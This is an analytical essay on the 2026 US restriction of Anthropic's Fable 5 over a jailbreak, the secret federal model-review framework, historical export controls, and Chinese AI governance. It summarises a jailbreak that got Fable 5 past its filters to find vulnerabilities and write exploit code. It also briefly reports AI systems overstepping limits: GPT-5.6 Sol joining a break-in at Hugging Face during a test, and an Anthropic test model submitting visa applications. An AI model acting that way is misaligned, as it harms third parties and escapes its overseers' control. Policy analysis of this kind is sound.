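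Over the next two weeks Anthropic reviewed the evidence with officials and trained a new filter. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for its remaining partners, including foreign ones, when it published *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

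### How a chat in Ohio can count as an export

US export law covers knowledge as well as goods, because a French engineer who studies controlled blueprints in Ohio can take home what she learned without shipping anything. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 counts releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export, which lawyers call a "deemed export". The Commerce Department treats it as an export to that person's own country. The rule normally exempts permanent US residents, but the letter, as Anthropic described it, covered "any foreign national".

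This rule is hard to apply to a chatbot customer. Unlike the engineer who sees the blueprints, someone using Fable 5 sees only its answers, never its weights or source code. In advisory opinions from 2009 onwards, the Bureau of Industry and Security had treated computing on someone else's server as a service, which is not in itself an export of software. Officials would have to argue that access to the model releases technology, or that its answers might contain technology, such as a working exploit. The rule fits Anthropic's foreign employees better, since some may work directly with the code and weights. Anthropic did not say in either statement which argument the department had relied on.

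Export law also lets officials move fast. The Commerce Department can write to a single company and require a licence for particular products or customers without first publishing a rule. It did this in 2022 to stop Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China. Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 act from the usual court review of agency actions. Judge Lin applied that kind of review when finding the Pentagon's designation "arbitrary and capricious". Anthropic could still have argued that the department had violated the Constitution or gone beyond the act, but those cases are harder to win.

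Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* concluded that AI companies would now have to consider whether they needed ways to check users' nationality. Until companies can do this, an order restricting foreigners' access can result in everyone losing access.

### Was Fable 5 dangerous?

The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon. They had found a way of wording requests that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

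Anthropic tried the same tasks on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tested could produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model. If these results are right, the technique gave attackers only what they could get from other models, and withdrawing Fable 5 did not protect anyone from it.

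This answers the particular report well, but it doesn't prove that Fable 5 was safe. A technique that gets slightly past a filter may get further once other people work on it. This filter restricted a model that Anthropic rates above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting flaws. Officials could reasonably have wanted a few days to find out how far the technique went. Anthropic's account also became less reassuring. On 12 June the company mentioned only minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and on 30 June it added the exploit demonstration. Anthropic may not have had the full facts at first, since it says the government had given it only verbal evidence.

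Officials' charge of "recklessness" is hard to assess because the letter did not detail the security concern. The charge would be strong if Anthropic had skipped testing or hidden a known weakness, but the government had helped test the safeguards, and Anthropic had said at launch that it was probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic argued that if every developer had to recall a product over a narrow jailbreak, nearly all new frontier releases would stop. That seems right, since every developer's safeguards have narrow gaps.

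According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This would be the best evidence in the case if CAISI, the best-placed independent tester, had published it itself. In June, *CAISI Letter* (2026), from US Senator Budd's office, raised reports that officials had directed CAISI to stop publishing its test findings. The public therefore knows CAISI's view only through the company whose product it tested.

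### Alarm or leverage?

Anthropic had spent the spring fighting the Pentagon in court, so people suspected that the order was a reprisal or a way to get concessions. The circumstances give this suspicion some support. Officials acted three days after the launch, on evidence they did not put in writing, and left weaker models with the same abilities on sale. Anthropic also ended up promising the government more access than before.

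Other facts make a reprisal less likely. The report came from Amazon's researchers, and the government lifted the controls after 18 days, once Anthropic had built a filter against the technique. That same month, officials also asked OpenAI, which had a Pentagon contract and better relations with the administration, to limit its next model. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) reported that parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 too. Nobody planning to pressure Anthropic would have wanted that. Anthropic itself called the order a "misunderstanding".

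Haste is the most likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out leverage. An official who acts in alarm can still realize a few days later what the company might offer to get its product back.

### What Anthropic promised and what users lost

When the government lifted the controls, Anthropic set out four commitments. Some of them continued work it was already doing.

1. Designated officials will get expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on them. Anthropic's technical staff will work alongside the government's testers.
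2. Anthropic will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and misuse, let them test the new safeguards it builds in response, and show them its threat reports before publication.
3. It will set up teams for joint research with the government and supply computing power for official tests.
4. It will work with the government and its competitors towards a voluntary standard for security and testing.

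The first promise is broader than the June order, which deals only with hacking ability and doesn't mention safeguards.

The new filter blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks more legitimate requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had already deliberately given Fable 5 an unusually wide safety margin, with filters that blocked many requests that were probably harmless, and users had complained about it. When the filter blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an answer from the older Opus 4.8.

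Filters of this kind mostly block honest people, because honest people send most of the requests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of every million coding requests are malicious. A filter that blocks 99 per cent of those and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the rest will stop 99 malicious requests and 9,999 honest ones. A stricter setting that wrongly blocks 2 per cent will stop about 10,000 more honest requests and at most one more malicious request.

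That trade-off can be justified if the one remaining request would do enough harm. In this case, however, Anthropic itself found that the blocked behaviour was routine defensive work that much weaker models could do, so an attacker could use one of those instead. If Anthropic's tests were sound, the new filter mainly satisfied the government and left programmers worse off.

### Amazon's several roles

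Amazon rents servers to Anthropic, sells access to Claude through its cloud service, and has invested billions of dollars in the company. It also builds competing models, and as a Glasswing partner it has an interest in how safe Anthropic's strongest model is. Any of these could be a reason to test Fable 5, which makes Amazon's motives hard to determine.

It isn't clear how the report reached officials. The Cairo Review repeated claims that Amazon Web Services had told officials about the jailbreak. Anthropic wrote only that the government "became aware" of Amazon's findings, which Anthropic then reviewed with Amazon, and it thanked its industry partners. Security researchers normally tell the maker of a product about a flaw first and give it time to respond. If Amazon went to the government before Anthropic had that chance, it helped turn a routine repair into a national security case, but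 if it told both at once, it did roughly what a regulator would want.

Cloud providers have some power over release even when they report nothing. Many businesses use Claude only through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. On 30 June Anthropic gave a date for Fable 5's return to its own services, but for those three providers it could promise only to restore access "as quickly as possible". If a provider stopped offering a model, its customers would lose access through that provider without any order from the state.

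No agreed scale existed for deciding which jailbreaks were serious. Anthropic has since begun to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily it can be turned into an attack, and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score close to zero on the first measure and low on the second. A shared scale could have prevented the suspension. But all the companies drafting it sell AI, so an agency would need to test it on its own cases before relying on the scores.

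### OpenAI agrees to wait

On 26 June, the day the government partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, although it had planned a wider release. The company might have needed to stagger the launch, but had not expected the government to approve each customer and limit the first group to about 20, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

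The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that the request came out of talks with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office. Sam Altman told employees in a memo that officials would approve customers one at a time during the preview. He also discussed the model that week with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department had sent Anthropic the export letter 12 days earlier.

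Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its own case as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. That description has some basis. The company received a request, not an order, and it had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's suspension, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It had also shown officials the model over the previous month. But OpenAI publicly objected to this kind of process becoming the "long-term default", presumably because it expected refusing such a request to have bad consequences.

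The limits were also stricter than anything in the order. Under the order, the government and the developer choose trusted partners together, and officials do not receive a list of customers to approve one at a time. The framework for choosing partners did not exist at that point.

GPT-5.6 went on general release in July. No approved customer is known to have caused harm, but that month GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the break-in at Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's tests. A list of approved customers could not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI was using the model itself.

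### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework by 1 August, on schedule. On 3 August the White House would not say what was in it or when companies would start using it, according to *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026). *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials went through it on 4 August with a selected group that included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

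People briefed on the meetings described some of the contents to reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026):

- A covered frontier model must be closed, with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. The framework has no clear definition of either "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".
- During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment, few employees may use it, and detailed logs record who does.
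- Officials from several offices carry out the review together.
- Companies should submit versions close to the one they plan to release.

The last point is sensible, because a model's abilities can change a lot between versions. But it also means officials see a model late, when the company is already using it internally and wants to keep its launch date.

The review's weakest part is its exclusion of open-weight models, because nobody can undo their release, whereas a company can withdraw a closed model within hours, as Anthropic did. There are practical reasons for the exclusion. Washington has no authority over Chinese developers, which make the strongest open-weight models, and reviewing only American models could let those developers take over the market. But an American developer could now avoid the review by publishing its model's weights, which is riskier than keeping the model closed.

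Keeping the test secret is easier to defend than keeping the procedure secret. If the NSA published its benchmark, developers could train their models to do well or badly on it, and attackers would learn which skills worried the agency. An official told The Next Web that the procedure would not be broadcast to everyone "just because things are unclassified", conceding that there is no legal need to hide it.

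Smaller developers were also unhappy about early access for trusted partners. Nolan (2026) reported critics' warning that Washington "may be quietly deciding who gets a head start". Early access is valuable to a security company, and a developer that isn't part of the discussions can't put its customers forward.

Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that the advocacy group Protect Democracy had sued for the documents by early September. The government responded with 132 pages of records. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, the cognitive scientist and AI critic Marcus (2026) qualified the "partly" in his headline as "very partly".

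### Did later models go through it?

In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference, "We want access to all the models". He described many conversations with frontier developers but did not name them or confirm that any had supplied an unreleased model. Defense One concluded that his remarks did not establish whether the programme was fully running. "Access" could mean anything from an ordinary account on a company's service to a copy of the model inside a government network.

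That leaves the framework's role in the autumn's most important releases uncertain. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September with a "Critical" rating for cybersecurity, so it should have been an obvious candidate for the label of covered frontier model. It is not publicly clear whether the NSA applied the label or whether the government had its 30 days. Anthropic had separately promised early access to its later models, so officials may well have tested them outside the framework. Semafor reported that the framework was expected to mirror evaluations already under way, which would make it hard for outsiders to tell the two apart.

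Kosiba's eagerness also reveals a conflict of interest, because the NSA wants to use the same models that it judges dangerous enough for early government access. A separate directive in June required intelligence and defence agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff "without delay". A low threshold would bring the NSA more models sooner, and since the benchmark is classified, outsiders could not tell whether the agency's interest in using the models had influenced it. The order requires limits on how the government uses a model during early access, but officials and developers agree those limits in private.

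### The Super Intelligence Force

In the "morally binding" accord of 29 September, the companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. The text says it "may make sense to codify these steps" later, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. They list leaders of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and xAI as signatories, but nobody from Amazon or Microsoft, although both sell other developers' models through their cloud services.

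Five days later, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, federal personnel director Scott Kupor, and Emil Michael of the Pentagon. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

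The group adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October. The charter gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. The group asked the president's science advisers to report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. It did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Clayton and the national cyber director will run a working group on the accord.

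The most practical item is a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. It might have helped in June, when Anthropic and the government were arguing over a report that Anthropic wasn't sure it had seen. The group's leaders have told companies they will not tolerate "delayed notification", but Stan does not describe any penalty. The first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

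Michael will build the system. He negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon and then wrote the memo that justified calling the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic would therefore report its own failures to an official who has already used its conduct against it. Other developers will have noticed this, and a neutral office such as CAISI would probably receive more reports from every developer.

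### Is release still voluntary?

The framework is legally voluntary. A developer may decline early access, choose its own launch date and ignore the accord without breaking federal law. The framework is also voluntary in practice for developers of open-weight models, because it does not cover them. It probably does not cover many makers of less advanced closed models either.

The choice is much less free for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because even a polite government request carries much of the force of an order. They have seen the Commerce Department remove a product from the market on a Friday evening and OpenAI accept a customer list it did not want. Each company also sells to the government and wants its help with power lines, chips and contracts.

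Yet a licence with written reasons and a right of appeal would protect companies better than the present system does. Anthropic let the government test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but three days after it the company still lost the right to sell the model to foreigners. The June order also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer couldn't sue if officials kept a model for longer than 30 days or shared its secrets. That helps explain why Anthropic, in its statement protesting against the suspension, also asked for a law that would let the government block unsafe releases.

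If a developer with a covered model refused to give early access and launched on its own date, the result would show more clearly who decides. The developer might face no consequences, but after what happened in June, few companies with a product to sell would want to be the first to try.

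## Did controls on earlier dual-use technologies work?

The United States had tried to control dual-use technologies long before the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5. It kept nuclear technology in government hands for eight years, then let private companies build reactors under licence. It treated encryption as a weapon for decades before largely giving up. With other countries, it restricted exports of hacking tools, then spent years rewriting rules that hindered people who repair software. No control permanently stops a technology from spreading, so a fairer test is how long each one delayed the spread and how much the delay burdened everyone else.

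### Nuclear technology

After the Second World War, the War Department backed a bill that would have given the armed forces a large role in atomic energy. Many scientists who had worked on the bomb objected to military control and to the bill's harsh secrecy rules. Congress created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission instead. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave the government control over the production, ownership and use of fissionable material, the enriched uranium and plutonium that bombs need. The Act also cancelled patents on inventions useful only for making that material or for weapons, with compensation for the owners, and restricted information so tightly that even Britain and Canada, which had helped to build the bomb, could no longer get it.

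The state thus had the right to make nearly every decision but divided that authority between offices. According to President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, under President Truman the AEC kept custody of almost all the weapons because officials feared the military might use them too soon. The armed forces later got custody of nearly the whole stockpile but still needed the president's authorization to use it.

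By 1954 the Soviet Union had tested both an atomic bomb and a thermonuclear device, so American secrecy protected much less. Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act to let private companies build and run reactors under licences from the Atomic Energy Commission. Senators who favoured public power stations objected that private utilities would profit from taxpayer-funded research. The government kept ownership of the reactor fuel for another ten years.

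Nuclear controls worked better on material than on information. Soviet spies got into the wartime bomb project, and the American monopoly lasted only four years. But *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) points out that only ten countries have ever acquired nuclear weapons, whereas President Kennedy feared in the 1960s that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. One of the ten, South Africa, dismantled its arsenal. Export controls deserve only part of the credit, because treaties and American promises to defend allies also gave countries reasons not to build a bomb. Vermeer adds that Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology, probably sped up the spread of weapons, though it also produced much of the later inspection system.

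### Encryption

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. The US government was almost its only American user until the 1970s, and the State Department licensed its export under the same law as tanks and missiles. Then academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets two strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Banks and online shops later depended on it.

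The NSA feared that cryptography research would stop it from reading foreign messages, but it failed to persuade the National Science Foundation to stop funding the work. According to Vermeer, it also warned an engineering institute that a conference on cryptography would break arms-export rules, which led to hearings in Congress. In 1979 the agency tried talking to the academics instead, and they agreed on a limited security review of research papers. That agreement broke down over the next two decades, as businesses came to need encryption and felt that officials were ignoring them.

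In the 1990s, companies could generally export only weak encryption, often with 40-bit keys, or systems that kept a spare key for the authorities. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough that in 1995 a French researcher broke a message protected by the export version of Netscape's browser in eight days, mostly on idle workstations.

Software companies objected to the controls because foreign rivals could sell stronger products. Civil liberties groups also objected. One of them, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, represented Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. The State Department had refused to let him publish the program's source code (the version people write and read) or a paper explaining it. In 1996 a federal court ruled that source code was speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional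 restraint on it.

President Clinton had moved control of civilian encryption to the Commerce Department a few weeks before the court struck down the licensing system. Commerce still required a licence, so Bernstein continued his case. An appeals court agreed with him in May 1999 but withdrew its opinion to rehear the case. The government loosened the rules before the rehearing, and the appeals court sent the case back to the lower court in April 2000, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The case ended in 2003. The popular claim that Bernstein established that "code is speech" therefore rests on a withdrawn appeals ruling with no legal force, though another appeals court reached a similar conclusion about source code in 2000.

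Under the rules of January 2000, companies could export most consumer products with strong encryption after a technical review, and programmers could post source code online if they notified the government. The lawsuit was only one reason for the change. The National Academies had concluded in a 1996 report that the benefits of wider encryption outweighed the drawbacks, and Congress was considering bills to relax the controls.

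Vermeer thinks the export controls probably limited the spread of strong encryption abroad, but that determined users, who may have worried the NSA most, got it anyway. He also cites some evidence that American software firms lost sales to foreign ones. The controls also made Americans less safe, because programmers built the weak export versions of encryption into common standards and never removed them. In 2015, fifteen years after the rules requiring weak keys ended, researchers found that attackers could still trick some modern browsers and websites into using them.

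### Intrusion software

The controls on hacking tools began as a human rights measure. After the Arab Spring of 2011, journalists and activists found that Western companies had sold surveillance technology to governments such as Muammar Gaddafi's in Libya. Britain and France proposed controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries (41 at the time) that agree on lists of sensitive exports and then write them into their own laws. In December 2013 the members added to the lists tools for "intrusion software", meaning programs that get past a device's protections to take data or change how the device works. Maurer and Diamond (2015), in *Data, Interrupted*, point out that the controls covered the systems for creating, operating and delivering intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

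In May 2015 the Commerce Department published a draft rule that went further. It would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada, with some exports presumptively refused, and it specifically mentioned zero-day exploits. Google, Cisco, Symantec and many independent researchers objected. The Bureau of Industry and Security received almost 300 comments, many warning that the rule could cripple legitimate research, according to its *Information Security Controls* (2021). A researcher in Texas who found a serious flaw in a German company's product might have needed a licence to explain it to the company.

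Licensing requirements were already hampering defenders elsewhere. Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Japan because licences were difficult to get. The contest paid researchers for zero-days and reported them to manufacturers. Zerodium, which bought zero-days for its private clients, offered to buy the contestants' discoveries instead, but it had no commitment to getting the flaws fixed.

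The United States withdrew its draft and went back to Wassenaar. In 2017 the members narrowed the controls to tools for commanding and controlling intrusion software, and exempted technology shared to report vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. The US rule of October 2021 added an exception that allows most exports without a licence. The exception leaves out many sales to foreign governments on US lists of concern, and any sale where the exporter knows or has reason to know that the buyer will hack systems without the owners' permission. The rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

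It is much harder to tell whether these controls protected dissidents. Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company with clients in Sudan and Uzbekistan, said it was complying and would ask Italy for permission to export. Gamma, a British-German competitor, opened an office in Switzerland and applied for licences there. Israel never joined the arrangement, and the Israeli company NSO Group sold its Pegasus spyware under Israeli licences to governments that used it against journalists. The controls made some companies ask for permission to export, which is useful if licensing officials care how the customer will use the product.

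Katie Moussouris, who helped renegotiate the arrangement, thinks officials repeated the mistake of 2013 when they restricted Fable 5. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argues that the restriction hurt defenders without hindering attackers. The parallel is good, since finding and fixing flaws was again part of what officials restricted. But the 2026 controls ended much sooner, and officials were dealing with one company that could change its product.

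### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Company leaders mention nuclear technology more often than the other two precedents, but scholars disagree about how much it can teach us. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on the analogy and concluded that it can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and provides warnings. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed giving an international body control of dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, seeing it as a way to preserve American dominance, and a similar plan for AI could fail for the same reason. These are convincing reasons to study nuclear history, but they do not show that a government should copy nuclear law.

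Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic come closer to proposing that in *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (The National Interest, 2025). They praise the 1954 act for letting companies develop nuclear technology under a single federal regulator, and credit this system with decades of safe American leadership. But the AEC had to both promote and regulate nuclear power, and in 1974 Congress abolished it and gave the two jobs to separate agencies. An AI regulator that also wanted to use the best models, as the NSA does, would have a similar conflict of interest.

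Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the analogy in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. They make three objections:

- AI is useful almost everywhere, while nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy.
- AI needs no input that governments can withhold as they can withhold plutonium or enriched uranium.
- Even an old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of an AI model depends on how well it performs.

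They would rather build on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for a technology that nearly everyone uses.

Their point about usefulness is the strongest, because strict controls are much easier to maintain when few civilians want the product. Their point about value partly supports controls. If a model matters mainly because it is better than a rival's, delaying the rival by a year helps even if the rival eventually builds an equally good one. Delay helps less against criminals, because a hospital with unpatched computers is in danger as soon as attackers have a model that is good enough, even if someone else has a better one.

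Governments may be able to withhold some parts of AI but not others. Horowitz and Kahn themselves call computing power the closest equivalent to uranium, and note that one company makes most of the advanced chips, using machines from a single supplier. Hatz reports that some researchers want to adapt nuclear-style controls to chips for this reason. These researchers admit that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and that nuclear technology has no real equivalent of publishing a model's weights.

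### Where frontier models fit

Vermeer compares technologies partly by whether they depend on physical assets that someone can control, as nuclear technology does but encryption does not. The table compares the parts of frontier AI with the three earlier cases on four features.

| Technology | Scarce physical input | Ease of copying | Suppliers | Civilian demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Hard: a design is useless without the material | A few governments | Very small for weapons-grade material, larger for reactor fuel |
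| Encryption | None | Very easy | Many companies, academics and hobbyists | Very large by the late 1990s |
| Intrusion software | None | Easy, though patches make exploits useless | Specialist firms, researchers and criminals | Small for the tools, large for knowledge of flaws |
| Chips for training | The chips themselves, and the machines that make them | Very hard | A few companies in a few countries | Very large |
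| Closed weights | Chips to run them | Easy for anyone who gets the file | A few companies | Very large for access, small for the file |
| Open weights | Chips to run them | Very easy | A growing number, many of them Chinese | Very large |

Chips are the part of frontier AI most like the nuclear materials that states managed to control. Smugglers have to move them physically, and a country that can't buy the best chips needs years to learn to make them. But millions of ordinary businesses need the same chips as armies do, which wasn't true of enriched uranium. States can therefore limit who gets chips and how many, as the United States does with China, but they can't keep chips to themselves as the US Atomic Energy Commission kept plutonium.

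Closed weights have more in common with a secret bomb design. Few people hold them, so a government that wants to restrict them only has to deal with a few companies. It can also have a company withdraw a model from customers who have only used it over the internet, which officials could never do with encryption products. That control would end if a spy copied the weights or a competitor built an equally good model. The Soviet Union both spied on the American bomb project and developed its own. Stolen weights are easier to use than a stolen bomb design, because they run on chips that are already on sale, while a bomb requires plutonium. Governments can therefore control closed weights for a time, but probably for less time than the American nuclear monopoly lasted.

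States failed to control encryption, and open weights resemble it in two ways. Nobody can recall published copies, and a ban in one country doesn't stop developers elsewhere from publishing. Lawfare reports that by July 2026, Chinese open-weight models accounted for roughly 61 per cent of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. One service doesn't represent the whole market, but the figure suggests that American restrictions alone would leave users with plenty of alternatives.

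Businesses would also resist controls, as they did with encryption. An industry letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August called open-weight models an important part of the foundation for American leadership. ComplexDiscovery reported that the number of signatories grew to 77, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic or Amazon.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the closed weights of the most powerful models, but exempted open weights because it judged that their benefits outweighed their risks at the time. The exemption avoided a fight like the one over encryption, but it meant the rule did not restrict the weights that anyone can copy. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

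A government that tried to restrict open weights could also face a new version of Bernstein's lawsuit. EFF argues that controls on AI models raise the same free-speech concerns as the old controls on encryption. Rozenshtein (2024) disagrees in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. He argues that programmers read source code to understand each other's ideas, but even an expert cannot read billions of weights that way, and the weights' main purpose is to instruct a machine. His distinction is persuasive for the weights themselves, but it gives the government less support for restricting research papers or training code, which people do read.

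Even if the government won in court, it would still have to act before publication. The exemptions for people who report flaws came four years after the original controls and took about four more to reach US law. Open-weight models, by contrast, have been matching the abilities of the best closed ones within months.

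## How do China and US allies approach control of AI?

Most of the open-weight models that weaken Washington's control of AI come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. These companies compete with one another, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, and Beijing can usually get them to do what it wants without taking them over. US allies can regulate the models that companies sell in their countries, but they build few frontier models themselves, and Washington can order the American suppliers to stop serving foreigners.

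### How Beijing directs companies it doesn't own

Of China's controls on AI, registration is the closest to a licence. Since August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence Chinese public opinion has had to assess its security and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before opening it to the public. Under an accompanying standard, the company writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of them. The company also writes at least 500 harmless questions, and the model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a sample of those. The regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025.

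The questions a model must refuse in China's test mostly concern political content and discrimination, so a model could pass and still be very good at breaking into networks. The rules also exempt research and internal use. China has a compulsory test, which the United States lacks, but designed it mainly to control what chatbots say.

The state is also a large customer and a supplier of computing power. The Cairo Review reports that officials have pushed the biggest state-owned firms to invest in computing and support open-source work. China's five-year plan for 2026–30 covers government purchases of computing services, the leasing of computing power and a national system for monitoring and allocating capacity. A company that trains on state-backed machines and sells to state-owned firms has good reason to listen to officials. In 2025 the regulator reportedly told large technology companies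 to stop buying certain Nvidia chips, which steered them towards Chinese ones.

The Communist Party can also influence companies in less visible ways. It has branches inside many private companies, and officials can give "guidance" that never appears in a law. At ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, a state-backed investor holds 1 per cent of an important Chinese subsidiary and appoints one of its directors.

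China's planning targets influence AI developers indirectly, by creating demand. The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Local officials and state firms buy models because they have to show progress, even though the policy doesn't specify what DeepSeek should build.

### Does this make nationalisation unnecessary?

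The Cairo Review argues that Beijing already has most of the control over AI companies that a state takeover would give it. Beijing can influence a company's release dates, customers and chips. A takeover would add control of the board and the profits, but it could drive away engineers and investors. In policy documents, Chinese officials promise better pay for talent and support for private firms, which suggests that they know the risk.

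The Cairo Review expects Beijing to take harder measures only in unusual conditions, such as a crisis over Taiwan, a serious AI accident or an indispensable company that resists guidance. Even then, Beijing would probably start with stricter licensing, compulsory government access and direct instructions.

China differs most from the United States in how much say companies have over permitted uses. Anthropic was able to refuse the Pentagon, sue it and win in one court. A Chinese company that objected to a military use could perhaps delay or negotiate quietly, but it would be unlikely to win a public dispute with the army.

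Steering can also slow companies down. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips. Persistent technical problems forced the company back to Nvidia chips for training and delayed the model by months. The Cairo Review uses "over-steering" to describe the broader danger that interventions which are bearable individually will together leave engineers little room to experiment.

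Official guidance seems to have done limited damage so far, since Chinese developers have stayed within months of the American leaders. They might have been closer without it, but American chip controls also held them back, and nobody can cleanly separate the two effects.

### A promised law and a warning in *Qiushi*

China still has no single national law on AI. On 3 November 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission, its planning agency, promised to speed up work on a basic and comprehensive one, Caixin reported. Officials also plan safety standards covering models from development to deployment but gave no timetable, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026). If these standards include tests of what a model can do during development, they will cover dangers that the registration questions miss.

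Loss of control is one of those dangers. The Straits Times (2026), in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, says Chinese policymakers have prepared for some of the risks that worry Anthropic's researchers. On 16 November, an essay on global AI governance in *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It said that during an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that people did not expect and even threaten human survival.

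According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this passage the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post cautions that some readers may take the passage as the journal's own view, and that the essay does not call for slowing down. *Qiushi*'s website repeated the passage on 27 November, so the editors apparently stood by it.

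The *Qiushi* essay is good evidence that party officials can now discuss extinction openly, but weak evidence that policy has changed. Zhipu says it wants its next model to be "fully self-training", which is close to the process *Qiushi* was warning about. If Beijing stopped or delayed such a project on safety grounds, that would be much stronger evidence of a change in policy. Most of the essay is about other complaints, including "unilateral export controls" and rich countries' dominance. It cites World Bank figures that a few developed countries have 87 per cent of large models and 91 per cent of the industry's venture capital.

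### Do Chinese AI companies work for the military?

The Cairo Review found no evidence of deep military work by Chinese AI companies. It contrasted them with Anthropic, which had placed engineers inside the NSA to help with cyber operations against China.

US officials have accused the Chinese AI companies Zhipu and DeepSeek of helping China's military. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Zhipu on a trade blacklist for allegedly helping to modernise China's armed forces, which the company said had no factual basis. That June a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services, and that its name appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and related organisations.

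Those records don't prove that DeepSeek cooperated with the military. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so a military institute can install a model without the company's help or knowledge. In 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers had done the same with an American model, building a chatbot on Meta's Llama against Meta's terms. The anonymous official also accused DeepSeek of supplying services directly to military institutes. That would be cooperation, but the accusation rests on the official's word.

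Fried's *Who Governs the Machine?* quotes the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think-tank, as saying that the Chinese Communist Party "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector". This describes what Beijing could demand, which is a good reason for caution, but it isn't evidence of what a particular company has done.

The Cairo Review's finding also has a weakness. Much of what we know about Anthropic's military contract came from lawsuits and reporters, and China has little comparable litigation or reporting. The PLA almost certainly uses Chinese models, and some developers probably help it. But there is no public evidence that Chinese developers work with the PLA on the scale of the American companies' Pentagon contracts.

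### How each government misreads the other

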